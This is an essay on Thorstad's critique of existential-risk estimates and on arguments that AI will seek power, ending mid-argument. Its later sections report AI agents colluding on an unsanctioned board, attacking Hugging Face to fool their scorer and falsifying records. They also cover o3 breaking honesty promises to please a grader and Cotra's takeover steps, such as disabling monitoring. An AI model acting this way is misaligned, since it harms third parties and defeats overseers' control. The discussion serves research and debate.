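# David Thorstad's "regression to the inscrutable" critique of AI-risk arguments

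## What the phrase means, and the climate and pandemic cases behind it

"Regression to the inscrutable" is the philosopher David Thorstad's name for a pattern he sees in how some people estimate the chance that humanity will end. When researchers look closely at a danger such as climate change and find it unlikely to kill everyone, people who believed the overall risk was high move their confidence to dangers for which evidence is very hard to get, above all future artificial intelligence. Thorstad is mostly describing effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The movement's donors fund a good deal of work on such dangers.

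An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A plague that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors rebuilt. Nobody can estimate such a risk by counting past cases, since there are none, so the numbers in this debate are credences, the probabilities that people assign to claims. A credence depends partly on the person's prior, which is the credence they held before weighing a given body of evidence. When the evidence is thin, the credence depends mostly on the prior, so two people who start at 1 in 10 and 1 in a million can read the same few pages and remain almost as far apart.

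Thorstad teaches at Vanderbilt University and previously spent three years at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a research centre with ties to effective altruism. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an early 2025 episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he said his contract there required him to spend half his time on longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. He came to admire effective altruism's work on poverty and disease and to distrust its turn towards existential risk. Thorstad (2023) explained in *Blog update* that he had renamed his blog from *Ineffective Altruism* to *Reflective Altruism* because the first name sounded harsher than he intended. In the same post he listed maximising expected value among the views he accepts or leans towards, and he told a reader that even a 1 percent chance of extinction this century should be "life-alteringly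 frightening". He therefore agrees with his opponents that extinction would matter enormously, but thinks their estimates of its probability are far too high.

Thorstad makes this case in his blog series "Exaggerating the risks". According to his second *Blog update* (2024), the series had by December 2024 covered climate change in Parts 2 to 5, AI in Parts 6 to 8 (a reading of Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI) and biological risk in Parts 9 to 17.

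### The wording, and two ways to hear it

The fullest recorded wording of Thorstad's critique is that effective altruists "place increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks". Pierson and Gibert read this line to him as a quotation from his writing, and he went on to discuss it without correcting it. He had already used the phrase itself by 14 May 2023, when he described "what I have called a regression to the inscrutable" as one of several familiar challenges to longtermism. His blog was then five months old, so he probably coined the phrase that winter or spring.

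A few days later a reader, Vasco Grilo, quoted it back to him as the last of three lessons from the series. The other two are that estimates of risk can be too high by orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that the evidence behind them is sometimes very slim. Anyone can check those two against a single estimate, but checking the regression requires comparing many. Grilo added a point that keeps the lessons distinct: people who know very little about a risk tend to name a figure between 1 and 90 percent, yet slim evidence is just as compatible with figures many orders of magnitude below 1 percent. Thorstad replied that Grilo had his view exactly right.

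Others in the movement had already noticed this pattern. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Garfinkel (2022) observed that people stay worried about dangers they cannot analyse but grow less worried about those they can. He wrote that someone studying climate change has models with a decent record, evidence from past swings in temperature, and precise concepts such as sea level, while someone studying AI risk has much less to go on. Garfinkel thought this pattern was to be expected of sensible people, whereas Thorstad treats it as a warning sign. Which of them is right is a question for probability theory.

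The quoted wording concerns how people spread confidence across a list of risks. This is broader than the charge that defenders of an argument about AI fall back on untestable claims when a critic presses them, and either charge could be true without the other. For example, a community could put most of its confidence in AI risk for testable reasons. Thorstad came closer to the narrower charge on the podcast, where he described people who watch one extinction story after another fail and then point to future nanotechnology, biotechnology or AI. But those people are moving from one risk to another. To find out whether defenders of the AI arguments also retreat to untestable claims, we have to examine those arguments, including Carlsmith's.

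### Ord's table

The broad claim needs a list of risks with numbers attached, and the standard one comes from *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord gave his personal estimates of the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The main entries, largest first:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
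| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity, such as dystopia or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

"Unaligned" AI means, roughly, AI whose goals are not the ones people intended. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, could not tell whether Ord's figure also included deliberate misuse or a slow handover of power to machines, because Ord discusses both but gives neither a separate number.

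The ranking roughly follows how hard each risk is to study. The top four entries add up to about 19 percent (more than 1 in 6 because they are rounded), and the next four to about 0.3 percent. The entry for unforeseen risks is the clearest example, because nobody can collect evidence on a danger that nobody has thought of, and Ord puts it some 33 times higher than climate change. The two pandemic entries make a better comparison, since the harm is of the same kind. There is a long record of what natural plagues do to populations and species but almost none for pathogens engineered to be worse, and Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his estimate for natural ones.

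But the table would look the same if Ord were right. The dangers that are hard to study are also the new ones, and because they are new, evidence is scarce and humanity's long record of survival offers little comfort. One table also can't show *increasing* confidence, which requires estimates from at least two dates. Pierson and Gibert report that Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, increased its grant-making on global catastrophic risks by 700 percent between 2019 and 2022, and that since 2015 a growing share of effective altruists have put long-term causes such as AI ahead of global poverty. These shifts in money and priorities are only indirect evidence about anyone's credences, since people also move money towards problems that others neglect.

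Ord told readers not to treat his numbers as precise and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA found even that surprisingly confident, and pointed out that the larger estimates could be too high by a much bigger factor than they could be too low. For example, a risk that Ord puts at 1 in 10 could be a hundred times lower, or much lower still, but it cannot be a hundred times higher.

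### Climate change

Thorstad's series began with climate change. Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate was for the far tail of outcomes. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020), it depended on climate change proving much more severe than many expect. Ord did not rule out disasters that kill billions without being existential catastrophes. Thorstad argued in Part 2 that the estimate lacked support. He then spent three posts on a much longer report that John Halstead wrote as part of the research for *What We Owe the Future*, a longtermist book by the philosopher William MacAskill. Nineteen experts vetted Halstead's work, according to a later *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*.

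In *Climate change and longtermism*, Halstead (2022) argues that RCP8.5, the worst of the standard emissions scenarios, now looks avoidable and that current policy points to a medium-low path. Some earlier work assumed that 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes of carbon were left in fossil fuels, but Halstead puts the recoverable amount at 1 to 3 trillion. Warming estimates have fallen as a result. Current policy once seemed to imply warming of 4°C above pre-industrial levels, but the most likely figure is now about 2.7°C, with roughly a 5 percent chance of 4°C. The chance of 6°C has fallen from more than 10 percent to well below 1 percent.

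The most important mechanism for extinction is a runaway greenhouse, in which warming feeds on itself until the planet is uninhabitable. Models suggest that this would take carbon dioxide concentrations of at least 3,000 parts per million, against about 415 when Halstead wrote, and he concluded that there is not enough recoverable fuel to get there. The Earth has also been more than 17°C hotter several times without losing all its life. Halstead built several models of direct extinction risk and struggled to get an estimate above 1 in 100,000 over all time from any of them. The main indirect risk is war, which could happen if failed harvests cause civil conflict that draws in great powers. His best guess for indirect risk was also on the order of 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000. He warned that his model of indirect risk uses numbers for things on which there is essentially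 no literature.

Thorstad concluded that large estimates of near-term climate risk have no credible scientific basis. That seems well founded for direct extinction. For indirect risk, the gap between Ord's and Halstead's estimates is smaller than it first appears. Ord's figure is about a hundred times Halstead's best guess, but it is at the upper limit Halstead found hard to exceed, and climate science covers war between nuclear powers less than any other part of the problem.

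In the same piece, Halstead rates engineered viruses, AI and nuclear war as more pressing than climate change at the margin, says their risks are much higher than people commonly recognise, and denies that they are speculative. He does not argue that these risks must be larger because the risk from climate change turned out smaller. His report fits the claim about which risks people are confident are high, but it gives no direct evidence that their confidence shifted from one risk to another.

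Ord has since judged, in *The Precipice revisited* (Ord, 2024), that existential risk from climate change has fallen. Emissions are heading for a path between the two lower scenarios, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide to 2.5–4°C, from 1.5–4.5°C. Much of the existential risk had come from the chance, about 1 in 6 on the older figures, that this warming would exceed 4.5°C. But Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen, because of the war in Ukraine, the coming expiry of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for arms-control work. This complicates the idea that scrutiny always reduces estimates of risk. Even so, Ord knew of no scientific pathway from an all-out nuclear war with current arsenals to human extinction, and Thorstad credits effective altruists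 themselves with showing how implausible that outcome is.

### Pandemics

Biological risk falls on both sides of the divide, since there is a historical record of natural pandemics but hardly any of engineered ones. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) searches Ord's chapter for the argument behind each number.

For natural pandemics, Ord's evidence is mostly reassuring. Bubonic plague killed a quarter to a half of the people in the worst-hit regions of Europe, and civilisation there faltered but recovered. Ord thinks the fossil record rules out an extinction risk from natural causes above 0.1 percent per century. Thorstad added that only one mammal species is known to have died out from disease, a rat on Christmas Island. Modern travel and crowding might have raised the danger and modern medicine might have lowered it, and Ord says it is hard to know which effect is larger.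 Thorstad could find no argument leading from this evidence to Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000. He said nobody thinks 10,000 reruns of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes replied on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that this was misleading because the right thought experiment is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far deadlier than COVID-19.

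The 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics matters more. Ord cites experiments that made bird flu transmissible between mammals, repeated laboratory leaks, and the Soviet weapons programme, which had 9,000 scientists and tonnes of smallpox. He also points to the spread of cheap biotechnology to people who might want to use it for mass murder. Thorstad accepts most of these facts but denies that they justify the estimate. A thousand-page study of the risky flu research, commissioned by the US government in 2014, modelled at most 80 million deaths and did not mention existential risk. Thorstad also quotes a weapons expert who judged that the Soviet programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Another forum commenter, Larks, replied that the most dangerous parts of such a programme would also be the most secret. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders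 have even less evidence for judging the risk.

Thorstad also relied on expert opinion, writing that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's claim. His critics did better on this point. A commenter called ClimateDoc traced the support for "most experts" to two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four. Another, JWS, noted that Thorstad had cited a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions, cut their median estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, but had left out the tournament's specialists, whose estimate rose from 0.7 to 1 percent. Grilo added that about 42 percent of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup. Thorstad called his claim uncontroversial and asked a sympathetic gene technologist in the thread to back him up, but he gave no count of experts. The objection holds, because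 a specialist median of 1 percent is lower than Ord's 3.3 percent (1 in 30) but hardly deep scepticism. It doesn't answer Thorstad's other complaint, that Ord's chapter contains no argument that reaches 1 in 30.

Thorstad says he cannot find an account of how a pandemic could finish off humanity partly because people will not give him one. When he asks effective altruists, they answer that the details are an information hazard, meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm. He told Pierson and Gibert that he had asked a very senior figure in the movement why they did not take the argument to the CIA, and got no response. This is the closest his biorisk case comes to the narrow charge, since nobody can test an argument that nobody may hear. Secrecy might still be the right policy if the danger is real, but then outsiders have to take the risk estimate on trust. Some details are public,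 though. In the same forum thread, Jeff Kaufman described two kinds of attack: a "wildfire" pandemic too contagious to stop, and a "stealth" one, like a worse HIV, that infects much of the world before anyone falls ill. His sketch shows how a small release could reach nearly everyone, but not that it would leave no survivors.

Byrnes raised the deepest objection, which is that Ord's estimate covers the whole century, and amateur biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it is now. Even if that were certain, he wrote, there would be no empirical support for it today, because 2085 has not happened. The same problem affects the newer worry that AI will help people build biological weapons. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes warnings based on limited evidence and continuing disagreement among informed people about how much to worry, partly because no such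 attack has occurred. Grilo thought Byrnes had given up on evidence too early. He suggested that researchers could check how laboratory accidents have varied as the cost of reading DNA has fallen, and project the trend forward. Ord had touched on similar considerations, but Grilo still found the step from them to Ord's 3 percent estimate ad hoc and opaque.

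## Arguments that AI will seek power, and what observed systems show

The best-known argument for existential risk from AI is that advanced systems would seek power over people and gain enough to disempower humanity permanently. It depends on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares this to driving, where people have many destinations but almost everyone has to stop for fuel. On this view, the danger comes from indifference rather than malice. If AI risk can't be assessed with evidence, at least one step in this argument should be hard to assess that way.

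### Carlsmith's six premises

Thorstad treats Joseph Carlsmith's version of the argument as a leading one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand the world well enough to see how power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, split the path to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a credence, assuming the earlier ones were true.

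| Premise (all by 2070) | Credence in 2021 |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great harm (say, over $1 trillion of damage) | 65% |
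| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith called the figure highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent, which is close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for the century.

Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because many of his readers could expect to be alive then. In a 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he told his audience that they would probably live to see these claims "falsified or confirmed". That is a fair promise for the first four premises, because they describe what AI systems will be like and what they will do. It is less useful for the fifth, because anyone who saw that premise confirmed could no longer do much about it.

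Carlsmith's argument relies on instrumental convergence mainly in its third and fourth premises. He claimed only that if a system makes plans in pursuit of a problematic goal, we should expect by default that it would also seek power in unintended ways in some circumstances. He called this an empirical claim, allowed that training might produce systems that never consider such plans, and named this step of the argument as one of the places where his abstractions were most likely to mislead. One of his few examples from real systems was a simulated game of hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded the agents only for hiding or for finding each other, and they learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place.

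### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad replied in 2023 in the AI posts of his blog series. He thought Carlsmith had mostly defended the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals, which is nearly trivial because it is true even of toddlers and toads. The argument also depends on the claim that such an agent would try to disempower humanity, and Thorstad said he had seen no argument for that claim.

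A paper from June 2026 gives the objection its fullest form. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in an existential catastrophe.

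Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So Goal Realization can be true of an agent when Goal Pursuit is not. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank for money, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world, so the step from Goal Pursuit to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even larger.

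Carlsmith had partly anticipated this. In 2021 he wrote that most people don't try to start a billion-dollar company, because the effort rarely pays, but that most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This explains why people who could gain from power often don't seek it, but it doesn't answer the bank example, in which Thorstad would get away with the robbery and his values stop him. The argument therefore depends on whether an AI's values would also stop it.

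Defenders of the argument that AI will seek power usually say that developers will deploy systems with goals nobody intended. Thorstad grants that this will happen to some degree. For example, one system, rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. But a system that slightly overvalued green tea would also be misaligned, and nobody would fear it. The argument requires misalignment so severe that a system would accept humans losing control in order to achieve its goals, and Thorstad says no known example is nearly that severe.

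He also thinks modern language models understand too much to make the mistakes in the classic stories. In one, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so it can test drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused for the right moral reasons.

The exchange is weak evidence because it shows that a model can give the right answer when someone asks about ethics, but not how it will behave in the middle of a task it is struggling to finish. Thorstad himself had drawn this distinction in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), where he discussed moral understanding and moral motivation separately and insisted that anyone who expects a severe failure of motivation must argue for it.

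### A theorem about keeping options open

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems would seek power. The result that Thorstad examines most closely is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, from 2021. They model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each one. The power of a state is how well the agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

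Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward from the best plan starting in state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. E is the average over possible rewards, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

The theorem counts the ways of assigning rewards to states that favour each choice. Suppose an agent can shut down for good or carry on and settle in one of three other states. If we assign four different rewards to these four final states in every possible order, shutdown is the best choice in only a quarter of the cases. The general result covers two choices that lead to separate regions, each reachable only through that choice. If the first region contains a copy of everything in the second, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour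 the first as favour the second. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so most shufflings favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad replies that "an AI would avoid shutdown" is the wrong conclusion for the argument to reach. It would help explain why people could not switch off an AI that was already trying to take over, but it gives no reason to think an AI would try, since even an agent with a harmless goal, such as saving the whales, would want to keep its options open.

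Thorstad then replaces the model's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large cluster of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 30 states against the original three, the same count favours Dreamland in 30 cases out of 33. Either engineers have an easy fix, or a clever agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states is little help in predicting what it will do.

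His last objection is to the shuffling. A man who helps an old woman across the street could have valued robbing her, and there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. That doesn't make him lucky to be decent, because his upbringing shaped his values, and training might shape an AI's values in a similar way. Dreamland seems to me a strong reason not to read the theorem as a forecast, but the comparison with upbringing leaves open what training does to an AI's values, which the theorem doesn't model.

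Thorstad therefore advises researchers to say what kind of power they mean and to state what they assume about a system's design, its ability to learn and its training, because strong conclusions about AI motives cannot come from almost no assumptions. He adds that the argument should be as strong as the concern governments now show. He objects that its defenders have left their central claim unsupported, but he does not say that evidence could never bear on it. Experiments can check much of what he wants researchers to spell out.

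### Carlsmith's reply

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) asked when it would be rational for an AI to try to take over the world. The AI would have to make plans, act on them, and include takeover among the plans it considered. It would also have to care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period for takeover to help achieve them. For example, taking over the world would not help an AI fetch someone coffee within five minutes if the takeover took longer than that.

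An AI's incentives would also have to favour attempting a takeover. They depend on how much it values its best peaceful alternative, how much it values a successful takeover, how averse it is to what it would have to do along the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. Suppose an AI values the peaceful option at 90, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It should try only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. If its aversion to the lying and killing involved lowers the value of a takeover by more than 10, it should never try. But if success is certain and it has no such aversion, any gain over the peaceful option is enough.

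This is why Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments, which he associates with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, rely so heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. He imagines someone who wants to spend the week with their family and make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let them keep checking the paperclip, but it would mean a month away from home, so they stay. A defender can answer that the AI would be powerful enough to have both. Carlsmith notes that this answer assumes even more power, and he says much the same about an AI that could only win control of a ruined world.

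The narrower charge, that defenders retreat to untestable claims under pressure, has some support in the AI literature. A defender can fill each gap in the account of an AI's motives by imagining a more powerful AI, which nobody can study before it exists. But Carlsmith pointed this out himself, and he argued that the incentives of weaker, earlier systems, which people can study, matter a great deal.

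In a footnote, Carlsmith called his 2021 report "somewhat guilty" of passing over these trade-offs and listed Thorstad among those who had already raised similar objections. He added that he had considered such costs and benefits from the start. He concedes that an AI with some reason to seek power may have better reasons not to, but he still thinks the situation would be extremely scary if some AIs could easily take over. He says it is an open empirical question whether developers can shape a system's motives well enough to prevent a takeover.

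### The attack on Hugging Face

Some evidence on that question comes from July 2026, when OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact on an unsanctioned message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI confirmed that number, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

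METR is an independent evaluator of AI systems. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and studied the message board along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The trouble usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible because of flaws in the test. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but they wrongly expected the automated scorer to check how they had done it. Groups of agents then looked for ways to fool the scorer, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and about 7 percent of the records that METR evaluated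 contained small falsifications by the agents.

The investigation had serious limits. It covered one week and left out a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except in cases it flagged. The investigators had too much material to read it all themselves, so they left much of the reading to AI models they described as often unreliable.

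In the LessWrong discussion of the *Brief independent investigation*, one commenter attributed much of the agents' behaviour to the test. The agents were told to hack, and according to the commenter, METR estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible to break in the intended way. This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour in ordinary office work. It is less of a challenge to instrumental convergence, which implies that an agent blocked from its goal will look for other means. Another participant wrote that people had predicted this kind of behaviour long ago, but admitted they had no detailed forecast of it. Carlsmith's 2021 report listed hacking, illicit coordination with other AI systems and resistance to monitoring as examples of power-seeking, but it gave no rates for them, so it would hardly have been refuted if no such incidents had occurred in July.

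The incident counts more strongly against Thorstad's use of GPT-4o. The agents had at least enough of the relevant understanding to see that the attack was out of bounds, and hundreds of them joined in. The incident also raises a doubt about his wording of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which refers to "a wide range" of agents, because the attackers were only a few percent of those OpenAI launched and Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only some systems to misbehave. However, at least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to deceive people. Carlsmith would call these inhibitions, and they show that some agents did not treat every useful means as acceptable.

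### Training and the wish to please a grader

One incident cannot show whether training tends to produce unintended aims, but Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model that tries to do what its developers want will behave the same as one that tries to score well with whatever process grades it, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

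The researchers ran this experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed much less.

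These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not describe a product anyone could use, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. Still, the result counts against Thorstad's expectation that misdirected goals will become rarer as systems grow more capable and meet more varied situations. But it falls far short of showing that the models want world power. A system that only wants a good grade on its current task has little reason to pursue a plan that takes years. A system that pleases graders to protect a longer-lasting aim would be more worrying, but Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish the two. Newer models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which will make their motives harder to establish.

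### The premises that observation can reach

Much of what Carlsmith's first premise describes already exists, since the July agents planned, delegated work and ran projects over several days. The incident and the o3 study also give some support to his third premise, because training produced aims and actions that OpenAI did not want. The agents took unsanctioned action on a large scale, but did nothing like the $1 trillion of damage in the fourth premise. In Thorstad's terms, there is now evidence for Goal Pursuit, at least in some systems, but not for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The agents were pursuing a passing score, and neither study tested whether AI could or would disempower humanity permanently. No experiment can settle the sixth premise, which is partly a judgement about what makes a future valuable.

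Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident felt more than 50 percent of the way to a full AI takeover. There is no agreed scale for that number, but she describes the remaining steps. Agents would set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, draw newer models into it and disable the monitoring. They would gradually gain control of the company while governments and armed forces came to depend on its systems. METR reported nothing of this kind from the week it examined. Cotra expects agents to be capable of the hidden operation within about six months, so researchers should be able to check her prediction by early 2027.

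## Does ruling out other dangers raise or lower the risk from AI?

Direct evidence about an AI takeover is still thin, so one might look for clues in dangers that people have already examined. If climate change and nuclear war probably won't end humanity, that could be a reason to worry more about AI or a reason to worry less. Pierson and Gibert put a version of this question to Thorstad in their 2025 interview. Thorstad likes the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and Pierson suggested that it might justify the pattern Thorstad criticises. On this reasoning, researchers can show that asteroids are unlikely to kill everyone but can't yet show this for AI, so most of the remaining worry should be about AI, though the total could still be small.

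Thorstad agrees with much of this. If near-term existential risk is substantial, he says, it has to come from exotic sources that are hard to evaluate. But he denies that anyone is entitled to assume it is substantial. He thinks that as the more plausible stories about extinction failed, people should have lowered their estimates for the remaining dangers "pretty heavily" too.

### The mistake somewhere in the book

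Gibert compared the situation to the preface paradox. An author has checked every sentence of a book and believes each one, but also knows that long books nearly always contain errors, and so admits in the preface that some sentence is surely false. Each belief seems reasonable, yet they can't all be true. Gibert imagined the author rechecking the first 50 of 5,000 sentences, finding nothing wrong, and becoming more suspicious of the rest because the error must be somewhere. That seemed backwards to her, and she asked whether people who worry about AI were reasoning the same way.

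Thorstad believes of each second of his life that it won't be his last. He knows that one of them will be, but this gives him no reason to pick out a particular second. Gibert asked him about a book of 50 sentences in which the first 49 turn out to be true. Thorstad answered that it depends on what the author already knows. If the author knows that one of the 50 is false, it must be the last one. Otherwise, the 49 true sentences are poor evidence that the fiftieth is false.

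Thorstad thinks the comparison fails because the author has independent evidence of an error. Gibert suggested that nobody has independent evidence of a coming catastrophe, only the case for each separate danger, and Thorstad said that was "absolutely right". He allowed that something will end humanity eventually, but it doesn't follow that the cause is one of ten dangers on a particular list.

In an invented example, ten dangers, including AI, each have a 1 percent chance of ending humanity this century. At most one of them can happen, so there is a 90 percent chance that none does. Researchers then rule out the other nine. That leaves AI, which started at 1 percent, and survival, which started at 90 percent, so the credence in an AI catastrophe rises to 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1 percent. The table compares this with two other ways of reasoning from the same research.

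| Assumption | AI before | AI after | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one danger happens, and probably none | 1% | 1.1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| Exactly one danger happens | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The total must stay at 10% | 1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Thorstad's phrase best describes the mistake in the last row. Someone used to thinking that the century is dangerous keeps their estimate of the total risk fixed after ruling out other dangers, and moves the probability they had given those dangers to AI.

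Ruling out the four dangers at the bottom of Ord's table can't explain his figure for AI. Their risks add up to about 0.3 percent, so ruling them all out would raise his estimate for AI only from 10 percent to about 10.03 percent. His 1 in 10 must be based on arguments about AI, or on the prior he held before considering them.

But the first row of the table doesn't support Thorstad either, because the total risk falls a great deal while the figure for AI rises slightly. If the dangers were independent, so that several could happen, the figure for AI would stay at exactly 1 percent. To show that it should fall heavily, he needs to show that ruling out the other dangers gives us evidence about the risk from AI.

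### Garfinkel's slot machines

In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Garfinkel explains how AI can dominate a list of worries without anyone raising their estimate of its risk. He considers the few dangers that seem most plausible at first, and gives each roughly a 10 percent credence of being a major threat by default. Someone with that credence should expect a 90 percent chance of good news if they could learn the truth, because the average of their possible later credences must equal their current one (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1). Researchers can get much of the way to an answer for climate change, and the news is mostly good, but they can't do the same for AI, so its estimate stays near 10 percent.

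In the comments he offered a toy model with two slot machines. Each machine either always pays or never pays, and the player starts with a 10 percent credence that each one pays. The player can't see the winnings but can do some research. One machine has a model number, so the player calls the manufacturer and probably learns that it never pays. The other has no markings, so the player's credence that it pays stays at 10 percent. If the first machine is ruled out, a rational player should prefer the unmarked one.

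Before the phone call, each machine accounted for half of the player's hope of winning. Afterwards, the unmarked machine accounts for nearly all of it, although the player's credence in that machine hasn't changed. Thorstad's phrase "increasing confidence" could describe a rising estimate or a rising share of the total, and only a rising estimate would be an error here.

Garfinkel expects that people who worry most about AI today will probably look over-worried to better-informed people in the future. He argues that their priority is still coherent, because they can't rule out the small chance that understanding the risk more clearly would make them far more worried. He adds that his argument doesn't apply well to people who already find the case for AI catastrophe close to decisive.

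One commenter on *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* thought 10 percent was far too high a starting credence, and expected about 99 in 100 such scares to drop to 1 percent or less on inspection. On that estimate, even if the remaining one proved certain, the starting credence should be at most 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or roughly 2 percent. Garfinkel replied that he meant only the most plausible scares, and that one like the collapse of honeybee populations should start below 1 percent. He thought 10 percent was reasonable for overpopulation if a reader had just heard of *The Population Bomb* and noticed how many experts took the idea seriously. Another commenter objected that a player with many machines would eventually find one that both pays and has a model number, and would forget about the unmarked one. Garfinkel accepted that his story works only if the list of initially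 plausible dangers is very short. His own list had six: nuclear war, AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change, and overpopulation or resource depletion.

This is a good defence of the ranking, but it takes the starting credence for granted and treats the risks as unrelated. It also describes the situation in 2022, when Garfinkel's example of an AI system to study was one that played video games. The Hugging Face attack and the experiments on o3 have since provided a little evidence about the risk from AI. This evidence doesn't settle whether the danger is real, but it isn't the good news that Garfinkel thought most likely.

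### When nine alarms have failed

If both machines came from the same factory, learning that the first never pays would be a reason to doubt that the second does. Thorstad reasons this way when he compares warnings about AI to the boy who cried wolf.

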